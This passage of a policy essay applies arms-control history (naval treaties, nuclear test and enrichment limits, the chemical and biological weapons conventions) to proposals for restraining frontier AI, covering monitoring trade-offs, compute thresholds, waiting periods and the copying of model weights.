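Here k is the cost of a secret attempt to arm, and λ is the chance the attempt succeeds before the other side can react. G is how much better off the cheat is after succeeding than after being punished. S is the total the deal saves the two sides, and τ is the chance that monitoring reveals an attempt that has not yet succeeded. The right side is the expected profit from cheating, and the left side is the most the cheat can expect to lose.

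Suppose that λ is 0.1, k is 1 and S is 10. If G is 50, cheating has an expected profit of 4, and monitoring has to catch at least a third of unfinished attempts. If G is 100, the expected profit is 9, and monitoring has to catch at least eight ninths of them. These illustrative numbers show why a weapon that would transform the balance of power needs much closer monitoring than a marginal one.

There is also a limit to how much monitoring a state can safely accept. The more the watching state learns, the more it may gain by attacking or by building up its own forces, and beyond some point the watched state is safer without a deal. A deal is possible only if cheating can be caught with less openness than that. Coe and Vaynman prove that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat.

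They find this trade-off between transparency and security in three periods. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing UN inspectors. The office in charge of hiding the weapons work also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to organise his overthrow. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have given it information it could use to target Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003.

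Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Spies and newspapers could count battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards. Factories that made civilian aircraft could quickly switch to making bombers, so limits on air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused inspections because they would have revealed how low its stocks of war material were.

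In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept the same inspections at home. After the Americans designed narrower inspections, the two sides agreed in 1987 to eliminate their land-based intermediate-range missiles. A sensor at a missile factory would show whether a missile leaving the factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

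Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and each could have other explanations. But the arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the trade-off matters. The missile treaty is the most hopeful of the three cases for AI, because negotiators eased the trade-off by redesigning the inspections without changing the missiles.

### Two properties of dual-use technology

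Almost every technology has both civilian and military uses, including many that states have managed to limit. So Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, compare technologies by how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use (distinguishability) and how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them (integration), rather than by whether they are dual-use. When distinguishability is low, inspectors have to look more closely to catch a violation, and close inspection reveals more information unrelated to the agreement if the technology is highly integrated.

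They use four attributes to judge how easily observers can tell a technology's military and civilian versions apart. The first is physical appearance, such as the heavy guns and armour that a battleship has and a cargo ship lacks. The second is whether the same equipment and methods produce both versions. The third is how the owner deploys the technology, for example whether a rocket stands on an open launch pad or in a hardened silo. The fourth is how fast someone could convert the civilian version to military use.

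Vaynman and Volpe describe integration using two attributes borrowed from economists who study general-purpose technologies: the range of tasks the technology performs, and how cheaply people can make and adopt one more unit of it. They rate military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery everywhere, for instance, but civilians use it for little besides setting off avalanches safely.

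To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform in the modern era. The list has 24 technologies, which yield 29 cases because some of them changed over time.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles from 1970, space technology before 1970 (2 cases). Treaties limited both. | Warships, aircraft, tanks, artillery and others (16 cases). States agreed some limits on most, and relied on spies and satellites or restricted what inspectors could see. |
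| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear and chemical technology, biotechnology before 1953, early long-range rockets, early firearms, hypersonic vehicles (6 cases). States reached agreements on the first three, with close inspection or a ban only on use. | Cyber weapons, recent drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology from 1953, space technology from 1970 (5 cases). The only agreement is a ban on biological weapons, without inspections. |

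Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right cell a "dead zone", because any inspection close enough to catch cheating would also expose too much else. Space technology moved into this zone over time. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence could tell scientific ones from weapons. In 1967 the superpowers signed the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit but doesn't provide for inspections. By the late 1970s both armed forces and businesses depended on satellites, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it.

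The superpowers then tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as such a weapon, and the Americans could not find a way to prove that it wasn't one. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections might help but would reveal too much about other American activities in space.

In 1964 the superpowers could not agree on a freeze on long-range rockets, partly because Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s missiles stood in silos, while space rockets had grown larger and stayed on open pads, and the two sides agreed on limits without inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the agreement to this change in the rockets. In an earlier paper, Vaynman and Coe instead credit better spy satellites. If better satellites made the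 agreement possible, better monitoring could do the same for an AI agreement. If the rockets had to change, military AI might first have to become visibly different from civilian AI.

Nuclear technology avoided the dead zone, though not for the reason Klyman and Piliero give. Vaynman and Volpe rate its military and civilian uses as *hard* to tell apart, since the same plants can make reactor fuel and bomb material. States accepted close inspection because nuclear plants are isolated from everything else. Knowing everything about a country's reactors would tell an inspector almost nothing about its tanks or aircraft. During negotiations over inspections in 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would steal nuclear technology secrets, but raised no wider military concern. They even saw a benefit, because inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

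The histories of satellites and rockets are the best evidence for the theory, because in each case the prospects for agreement changed when the technology did. The comparison between chemical and biological technology is weaker evidence. Vaynman and Volpe rate both as having few military uses and many civilian ones, with the two kinds of use hard to tell apart. They then put chemical technology and modern biotechnology in different cells, after examining whether military or commercial worries had mattered more in each set of negotiations. That may be a good explanation of what happened, but nobody could have predicted the difference from the ratings.

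### Where AI software belongs

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone. They predict that military AI will look like civilian AI, with any sign of its purpose hidden in the code. They also predict that states will refuse to show each other their algorithms, because doing so could expose many other military systems and commercial products.

AI software is poorly suited to restraint on nearly all of these attributes. A model's weights look the same whatever the model is for. Developers train a general model first and adapt it to particular work later, so civilian and military development are mostly the same. Armed forces may deploy models on separate networks, but outsiders can't see into those. Switching a model from one use to another can be as quick as typing a new instruction. Integration is also a problem, because armed forces can use the same kind of model for intelligence,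 logistics and maintenance, and each extra copy costs almost nothing.

Examining the model itself doesn't solve this problem either. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), existing treaties rely on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Researchers' methods for studying what happens inside neural networks don't yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

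This does not prove that general-purpose technologies cannot be restrained. AI is not among the 24 technologies, and the data set's rules would exclude it because they leave out technologies that improve weapons without being weapons themselves. Vaynman and Volpe say that most of what they left out, including electricity, semiconductors and high-performance computers, would also have fallen in the dead zone. No treaty limits these technologies, but Vaynman and Volpe explain that states had little reason to want one. So the history of general-purpose technologies contains no successful restraint by treaty, but also hardly any failed attempts, because states rarely tried.

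The theory also covers only agreements between states that need to check on each other. Italy closed its nuclear plants regardless of whether France did the same, and a government that restricts its own AI companies can send in its own inspectors without putting its military secrets at risk. Fear of falling behind a rival may stop a government from imposing such restrictions, but that fear comes from competition rather than from AI being general-purpose.

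For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting what states do instead of what they have. Klyman and Piliero agree, and cite a 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property by hacking, which didn't limit either country's ability to hack. They propose a similar pledge to limit the use of AI in influence operations. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can respond to a violation only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for disinformation, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond.

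### Banning a purpose

Chemistry is about as general as a technology can be. The chemical industry makes more than 70,000 substances, worth $3 trillion to $4 trillion a year, and supplies nearly every other industry. Yet almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and bans chemical weapons completely.

*The Tragedy of Productivity* explains such successes by saying that industrial chemicals differ from weapons, so the two are partly separable. Vaynman and Volpe's account suggests they are much less separable. The nerve agent sarin and the common industrial chemical ethylene glycol are both clear, odourless liquids. Many commercial plants could switch to making warfare agents quickly, and phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, has major industrial uses.

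The convention deals with this through a rule called the general purpose criterion. It counts every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless the owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose. The rule also covers toxic chemicals that nobody has invented yet. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A waterworks can keep chlorine to disinfect drinking water, but an army that puts chlorine into a shell has made a chemical weapon.

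Inspectors need something more definite, so the convention also has three lists of chemicals, grouped by how much peaceful use the chemicals have. Sarin is on the strictest list and phosgene on the loosest. The lists determine what countries must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but the ban also covers chemicals that aren't listed. For example, chlorine is on none of the lists (Vaynman and Volpe's appendix wrongly places it on the loosest), but using it as a weapon is still illegal.

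The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines its ban in much the same way. It prohibits biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification. But it has no inspections. The Soviet Union would have found them unacceptably intrusive, and the United States did not insist because it had already decided to end its own biological weapons programme, which it considered of little military value, and assumed that the Soviets had little reason to cheat. The Soviet Union secretly invested heavily in biological weapons, and other countries struggled to detect it. An attempt to add inspections failed in 2002.

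Western governments insisted that any chemical weapons treaty include mandatory inspections, and the Soviet Union accepted this in 1987. Negotiators then had to work out how to inspect thousands of civilian plants without exposing trade secrets or unrelated military work. They settled on "managed access", under which inspectors may enter any site but the host may lock documents in a safe and cover sensitive equipment. Members can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), citing a 2021 source, notes that none has ever taken place.

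Vaynman and Volpe trace the difference between the two treaties mainly to industry. By the 1990s chemical manufacturing was a mature business with few secrets left that would help a competitor, and regulators in many countries already inspected it. Chemical companies helped write the treaty's inspection procedures. Biotechnology companies depended on new discoveries, guarded them closely and opposed inspections. Governments also feared that inspectors who saw defensive research on diseases could learn how to use those diseases as weapons.

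The chemical and biological weapons conventions show that being general-purpose does not rule out restraint. States can ban part of a technology that the whole economy uses and define that part by its purpose. The chemical convention shows that they can sometimes inspect it too. But AI companies are more like the biotechnology companies of the 1990s than the chemical companies, since their lead over competitors depends on unpublished methods. Armed forces kept chemical and biological weapons in small special units, whereas they want AI for many kinds of work. And while the United States concluded that germ weapons were useless, no great power has concluded that about military AI.

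A ban based on purpose would also be harder to check for AI than for chemicals. If a plant holds tonnes of a nerve-agent ingredient and has no customers for it, inspectors can ask why. They would find no such clue in a model, because the same file can be used to design both drugs and weapons. Purpose still matters in law, because both conventions already prohibit developing the weapons they cover, with or without AI.

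However, many people who want to restrain AI worry mainly that developers with peaceful intentions will build a system they can't control. A rule that permits every peaceful purpose would allow them to build it.

### Does AI have a part that can be separated?

If very capable systems are dangerous whatever their purpose, an agreement has to separate their development from everything else, but not military AI from civilian AI. Katzke and Futerman (2024) apply Vaynman and Volpe's theory in this way in *The Manhattan Trap*. They accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed, but think that superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, belongs in the most favourable cell of the table. A project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which are hard to hide, and no army or industry can depend on a system that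 doesn't exist yet. Developers could also keep the computers that train such a system apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors would learn little about the armed forces.

The argument about integration is sound as long as superintelligence remains a distinct future invention. The argument about distinguishability is weaker. Katzke and Futerman would aim controls at projects that develop the most advanced general-purpose systems, but companies develop those systems to sell them. Outsiders, and perhaps the developers themselves, may be unable to tell a step towards superintelligence from work on next year's product. Katzke and Futerman note that the distinction could fade if developers learn to train across many sites or with much less computing.

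States could avoid having to distinguish civilian from military uses by restricting both. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, when the great powers could have banned all motor vehicles. Spies could have checked such a ban easily, but it would have meant giving up cars and lorries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes something like this for AI that would require giving up less. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in AI, regardless of who makes them or why, but let people keep the AI applications they already have. The world would still give up future models, which may be worth a great deal.

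Other proposals divide AI by activity. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a government could temporarily stop companies from improving their most advanced models by requiring them to use all their computing power to run finished models for customers. A looser version would reserve perhaps 70 per cent for outside customers and 25 per cent for safety research that others can examine, and auditors inside the companies would check compliance. The auditors would have to find out what the computers are doing, which is difficult, but they would not have to find out what the customers intend.

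AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies, without waiting for new technology that would make a deal cheat-proof. This access would greatly help to detect violations, but it would bring back the problem of disclosure. Coe and Vaynman's theory suggests that both governments would hesitate, because the auditors would see valuable commercial secrets and possibly military ones. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could solve this by reporting only whether each side complies. Both sides would have to trust it, though, and Iraq had good reason not to trust the UN's inspectors. Managed access and the factory sensor are better models, since they limited what inspectors could learn in the first place.

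The more a state expects to gain by cheating, the more monitoring an agreement needs. Katzke and Futerman believe that imperfect monitoring would be enough, because a race to superintelligence would endanger even the winner, through war, loss of control or the collapse of its own democracy. In their illustrative game, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will. If the lone racer gets 9 instead of 2, that chance has to exceed one half, and if it gets 10 or more, holding back is never the better choice.

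Coe and Vaynman's inequality leads to the same crux. A government that regards superintelligence as a decisive weapon has a very strong reason to cheat, so its rivals will demand monitoring that it may be unwilling to accept. If a government instead expects to lose control of superintelligence, it has little reason to cheat, and much looser monitoring would be enough. Whether AI is in the dead zone therefore depends partly on what governments believe about it and can't be determined from a table of technical attributes alone.

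Restraint may also become harder as a technology gains uses, as it did in space. The superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit when space technology still had few uses, but they could not agree to limit anti-satellite weapons once it had many. Superintelligence has no users yet, but if developers approach it through a series of slightly better products, businesses and armies will come to depend on each product before the next arrives.

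## If AI improves by degrees, where can a line be drawn?

An agreement to hold back only the most capable AI has to set a limit on capability. Critics doubt anyone can choose that limit sensibly, because AI improves by degrees.

In their AI Frontiers article, Kahn and Horowitz object that AI, unlike a first nuclear weapon, resembles aircraft carriers, machine guns, combustion engines and electricity, whose value to a state depends on how good they are. They concede that superintelligence might have an all-or-nothing effect if it gave its maker a lasting lead. But they call the concept ambiguous and unproven, and point out that AI has strategic value well short of it.

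Gradual improvement also weakens the incentive to stop. A company with a successful model can expect a slightly better one to sell too, and to be only slightly more dangerous. The same reasoning applies after every release, so no release is the obvious one to stop at, even if the series ends badly.

States have often drawn lines on continuous scales that have no natural boundary. It is harder to find a line that people will respect when they can make money just beyond it.

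### Battleships and bomb tests

Aircraft carriers are on Kahn and Horowitz's list, yet the great powers limited their size in 1922. The Washington Naval Treaty capped most carriers at 27,000 tons and battleships at 35,000. The battleship limit did not correspond to any technical threshold. Bigger battleships could carry more guns and armour, and the United States scrapped six of about 43,000 tons that it was already building.

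The battleship limit held for over a decade, partly because the treaty also halted most battleship construction for ten years. Navies soon found ways around the treaty. It capped each cruiser at 10,000 tons but didn't limit their number, so navies competed to build cruisers of almost exactly that size. In the 1930s Italy built battleships of more than 40,000 tons and declared them at 35,000. Germany, which had accepted the same limit in a later agreement with Britain, did the same. British intelligence largely believed the German figure, because observers can count ships but can't easily weigh them. In 1934 Japan gave two years' notice that it was leaving the treaty, and in 1937 it began building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

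In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear weapon tests above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Each side had to estimate the other's yields from shock waves in the ground, so they agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. The Reagan administration later accused the Soviets of cheating, but many seismologists thought it had misread the evidence, because shock waves travel more strongly through the rock under the main Soviet test site than under the Nevada site. In 1988 each side measured an explosion at the other's site, and the treaty entered into force in 1990.

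Both sides seem to have complied with the test limit, but it restricted them little. It did not apply until 1976, and both carried out tests above it before then. They also kept the bigger weapons they already had and kept developing new ones below the limit.

These cases show that a line can work without marking any change in the technology, as long as both sides accept the number and can roughly measure it. We can learn less from them about commercial temptation. A navy loses little by stopping at 35,000 tons if its enemies stop there too, because its strength depends on how its ships compare with theirs. Some of AI's military value is relative in the same way. But a hospital or a software company benefits from a better model whether or not its competitors have one, so a mutual limit on AI would mean giving up real benefits even if everybody kept to it.

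### Drawing a line by the effort remaining

Limits on uranium enrichment have a better rationale than numerical convenience. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers allowed Iran to enrich uranium to 3.67 per cent uranium-235, enough for power stations. Another common limit is 20 per cent, the threshold for highly enriched uranium. A plant has done most of the work needed to reach weapon grade before its uranium reaches either level.

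Engineers measure that work in separative work units. They first assign a value to each kilogram of uranium, which depends on the fraction x that is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the total value of the product and the waste, minus the value of the uranium fed in. If a plant starts with natural uranium and leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste at every stage, making one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90 per cent takes about 193 units of work.

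| Uranium-235 content | Uranium needed at this stage | Work done so far | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71% (natural) | 218 kg | 0 units | 0% |
| 3.67% | 26.6 kg | 124 units | 64% |
| 20% | 4.6 kg | 174 units | 90% |
| 60% | 1.5 kg | 188 units | 98% |
| 90% | 1 kg | 193 units | 100% |

A country that stops at 3.67 per cent still has more than a third of the work left, while one that stops at 20 per cent has only a tenth. How much warning others would get if the country changed its mind therefore depends on the enrichment limit, as well as on how much uranium the country has. The deal let Iran keep about 200 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 per cent, less than a third of what it would need for one bomb, and limited its centrifuges. American officials calculated that, with these limits, Iran would need about a year to make enough material for one bomb.

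The United States left the deal in 2018, and inspectors found that Iran stayed within its 3.67 per cent enrichment limit until July 2019. Iran then enriched uranium to 20 per cent in January 2021 and 60 per cent that April. The limit made each step a clear warning to other countries, but it could not hold Iran back once the deal had collapsed. The 20 per cent boundary has also influenced fuel-makers, who supply many research reactors with uranium enriched to 19.75 per cent.

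The same idea could justify a line for AI. A government that feared superintelligence could stop development while a lot of work remained, even if the last permitted model was harmless. But physicists can calculate how much enrichment work remains because they know what a bomb requires. Nobody knows how much computing or how many new ideas superintelligence would take, so nobody can say whether today's models are at the equivalent of 4 per cent enrichment or 60 per cent. Uranium enriched above about 5 per cent also has few customers, whereas demand for AI doesn't drop off at any known level of capability.

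### Counting the computing used in training

Existing laws that draw lines for AI mostly use the amount of computation in training instead, measured in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must then assess and reduce large-scale risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets the line at 10^26 FLOP. Developers of models above that line must publish information about their models and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

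Both laws let a company train a model of any size if it meets the obligations that apply, so these thresholds are closer to the rules on what a chemical plant must declare than to the battleship limit.

The great advantage of compute thresholds is that a developer can know in advance whether a model will cross them. The developer has to reserve chips and plan how long to run them, and multiplying the chips' combined speed by the running time gives a good estimate of the total computation. For example, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips can together perform roughly 10^18 operations a second. At full speed, they would take about four months to reach 10^25 FLOP, and 10,000 chips would reach 10^26 in the same time. Real training runs use only part of a chip's top speed, so they take longer but are no harder to plan. The AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks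 of learning that a model will cross its threshold.

The developer does the counting, but the EU can now check it. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

A FLOP threshold doesn't measure danger. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, describes the Act as regulating general-purpose models according to their capabilities, and the FLOP count is only a convenient proxy for these. Because the count can mislead in either direction, the Act lets a developer argue that a model above the line poses no large-scale risk, and lets the Commission designate a dangerous model below it. Better algorithms also reduce the computing needed for a given capability,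 so models with that capability can eventually fall below a fixed threshold. California's law provides for yearly advice, starting by January 2027, on whether to update its definitions.

### Restricting a combination of abilities

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre would keep a limit on computing as a backstop but draw the main line around what a system can do. He treats the danger as a combination of three properties: autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (performing them well). A self-driving car has autonomy but little generality, while a highly capable general model that only answers questions lacks autonomy. Aguirre is concerned about systems that are high in all three, which would match or exceed top human abilities and could replace people entirely.

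Aguirre would first make the developers of these systems strictly liable rather than simply ban the systems. Developers would be responsible for any harm, even if they had taken reasonable care, and in some cases criminally liable as individuals. A developer could escape strict liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable. Regulators would later add licences, and the most capable systems would need strong safety guarantees before anyone could develop them. Aguirre hopes these risks would lead companies to build more limited tools.

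Hard caps on computing would then block the path to superintelligence. Aguirre suggests an initial cap of 10^27 FLOP in total, more than any developer had used when the essay appeared in March 2025, and a limit of 10^20 operations a second on running a system. The total would include the computing a finished model uses to produce its answers, which a threshold on training alone misses. The speed limit is there because a system that thinks much faster than people is harder to supervise.

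Companies can profit from each improvement, and this proposal deals with that incentive better than a single threshold does. A company that reaches the limit on autonomous general systems could still invest in and sell better medical software or safer cars. But autonomy, generality and intelligence also increase by degrees, so regulators would have to choose a point on each of three scales, none of which has a unit like the ton or the kiloton. Aguirre admits that people will not all agree on whether artificial general intelligence exists, and therefore wants crisp rules for what governments prohibit while accepting grey areas in what they manage.

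It would often be hard to tell in advance which side of Aguirre's line a system was on. Developers may not know what a model can do until they have trained it, and they can later make a passive model more autonomous by connecting it to software that lets it act. Courts mostly decide liability after something has gone wrong, which is too late for an irreversible catastrophe. Licensing happens earlier, but auditors would then have to judge a system that doesn't exist yet. Aguirre still wants the decision made at that stage, because once a company has spent heavily on a system, it will be under great pressure to use it, and others will be tempted to steal it.

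### Making developers wait

Regulators could limit how fast AI improves instead of choosing a level of capability at which to draw the line. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, rejects a pause in AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). But he proposes legislation that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better AI models.

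Amodei accepts that AI self-improvement is a matter of degree, in a passage quoted in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). At one extreme, AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as making chips perform calculations more efficiently. At the other, a model might build its successor, and that one the next, without any human involvement or understanding. Amodei would draw the line between these extremes with a waiting period. After developing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the capabilities of future leading models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it.

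It is harder to say when a model is "significantly" more capable than to count days or know when a company has finished training a model. A company that improved its model in small weekly steps might never trigger the wait unless the rule added the steps together. Someone also has to decide which research counts as improving capabilities, and outsiders would need access to the company to check what its models were working on. Amodei's legislation would help by placing independent evaluators inside the companies.

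Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the company also delayed the start of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, so it could improve its safeguards.

These waits would probably slow progress only modestly, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Suppose a new model lets them work 20 per cent faster. In 60 days with the old model, they would do what takes 50 days with the new one, so a 60-day wait would set them back only ten days. These delays add up over successive models, and are longer when each model is a bigger improvement. Using a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence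 by about four months, and 14-day waits by about five weeks.

Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, even if companies applied it to every small improvement. Both estimates come from the same group's work, so neither independently confirms the other, and Lifland stresses the wide uncertainty. But if they are roughly right, the proposal would provide much less time than the extra year or two that Amodei has said could greatly reduce the risk.

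The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks the whole approach is too timid. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A speed limit gives people more time to work out where the danger begins, but it doesn't stop anyone from reaching it. The agency's power to extend the wait could matter more than the initial 60 days, if officials were willing to use it.

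### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic has also drawn a line at the point where AI greatly speeds up AI research. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a model meets this threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A doubling of the rate at which AI capabilities improve also meets it, provided that automated research is plausibly a substantial cause and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

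The policy defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If a normal year's improvements in computing and algorithms are together equivalent to a ninefold increase in computing, a year at double speed is equivalent to an 81-fold increase. Anthropic compares the current rate of progress with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. It therefore has to estimate how fast its researchers would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe directly.

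The policy lets Anthropic act when it observes or expects a doubling. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) follows the company's account through three versions of its share-offering prospectus. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current ones.

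Using expectations makes sense because tests of finished models show how fast research was going some time ago, so a company that waits for a clear trend may cross the line before noticing. But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Zinner notes that the withheld material includes forecasts for future models, and that the prospectus doesn't specify which models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

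Observation wouldn't have settled the matter either. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved leaned against that view. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's later estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the tests, so a line at exactly two falls inside the range. The superpowers had similar difficulty measuring the yields of nuclear tests, but they allowed for errors in advance and eventually measured each other's explosions.

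Crossing the line doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. Its policy commits it to ambitious security research, more monitoring of its own AI development, more thorough testing and published reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes a stricter earlier version, in which the company pledged to stop training a model that reached certain thresholds unless it could be sure the model would be safe. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026, arguing that a pause by one company could leave less careful competitors in the lead.

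That may be a fair account of the competition, but it shows that a line can do little to constrain the company that drew it. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Japan, by contrast, had to give two years' notice before building bigger battleships, so its rivals had time to respond.

### If progress stops being gradual

The objection assumes that AI will keep improving in small steps. Many people who want restraint expect this to change once AI can do most AI research. Each improvement would then speed up the next, and Aguirre sees no barrier at the human level that would stop this. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer.

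So far, progress is faster but still gradual, because a model that improves at twice the old rate still passes through every level in between. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, so Kahn and Horowitz's description of AI may not stay true for long.

A runaway process would make it easier to say where to stop. If one more step would start a rapid climb to superintelligence, that step would be more like a first nuclear weapon than a slightly better, slightly riskier product, and a government would have a clear reason to forbid it. Developers would still have to recognise the step in advance, and Anthropic has already noticed one significant acceleration only after it had happened.

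Faster progress would also shorten the warning that any line provides. After uranium is enriched to 3.67 per cent, 36 per cent of the work of reaching weapons grade remains, and better centrifuges do that work in less time. Similarly, if AI progress doubled in speed, a line drawn to give a year's warning at today's pace would give six months. Governments would have to draw the line earlier and give up more useful AI, or monitor developers more often.

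Tests of finished models would be the least useful guide in these conditions, because the next model might already be in training when the results arrived. Forecasts would come sooner, but companies have reasons to keep them secret. The amount of computing used in training is a crude measure of danger, but an inspector could check a developer's plans against a computing limit before training began, as long as the developer still needed many chips.

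## Can something that copies almost for free be held back?

A limit on training can only stop models that nobody has made yet. A finished model is a file, which people can copy in secret and send across a border with almost no visible trace. Klyman and Piliero point out that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists, by contrast, are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border.

Easy copying doesn't affect every part of AI equally. The ideas behind a model, its weights and the computers that run it spread in different ways, and some are much easier to hold back than others.

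### Ideas, weights and running systems

Ideas spread through papers and through researchers who change jobs. Ideas are the hardest to contain, because someone can think of a rival's method without ever having seen it.

Nobody rediscovers a model's weights independently, because two training runs produce different numbers even when the models are equally capable. A rival who wants a particular set of weights needs a copy of the file, which the owner controls until someone publishes, leaks or steals it.

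A running system also needs hardware. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and a link that carries 100 gigabits a second transfers it in 80 seconds. But to run the model at a useful speed, a computer has to hold all of it in fast memory. Nvidia's H200, an accelerator (a chip specialised for AI), has 141 gigabytes of this memory, so the model needs at least eight of them.

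Serving many people takes far more hardware than running one copy. If eight accelerators could serve 50 users at once, a million simultaneous users would need 160,000 accelerators. A thief could have the model file within minutes but would need an enormous data centre to compete with the company that made it. But a criminal gang or a spy agency may need to run only a few copies.

Some real models are already larger than this example. According to Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026. At one byte per weight, its file would still take under four minutes to send over the same link, but running the model would take at least 20 of those accelerators.

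Even if a company keeps a model's weights private, other developers can still copy some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model to imitate them.

### The skill that a blueprint leaves out

Information about nuclear weapons also spread, but information alone was not enough to build one. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible, but they had no fissile material and were not asked to build the bomb.

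Building a weapon also takes tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people learn by practice and can't fully write down. Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They found that the designers relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and nuclear tests. They argue that if a generation of designers retired without training successors, the world would partly "uninvent" the bomb, because later builders would have to redevelop the skill.

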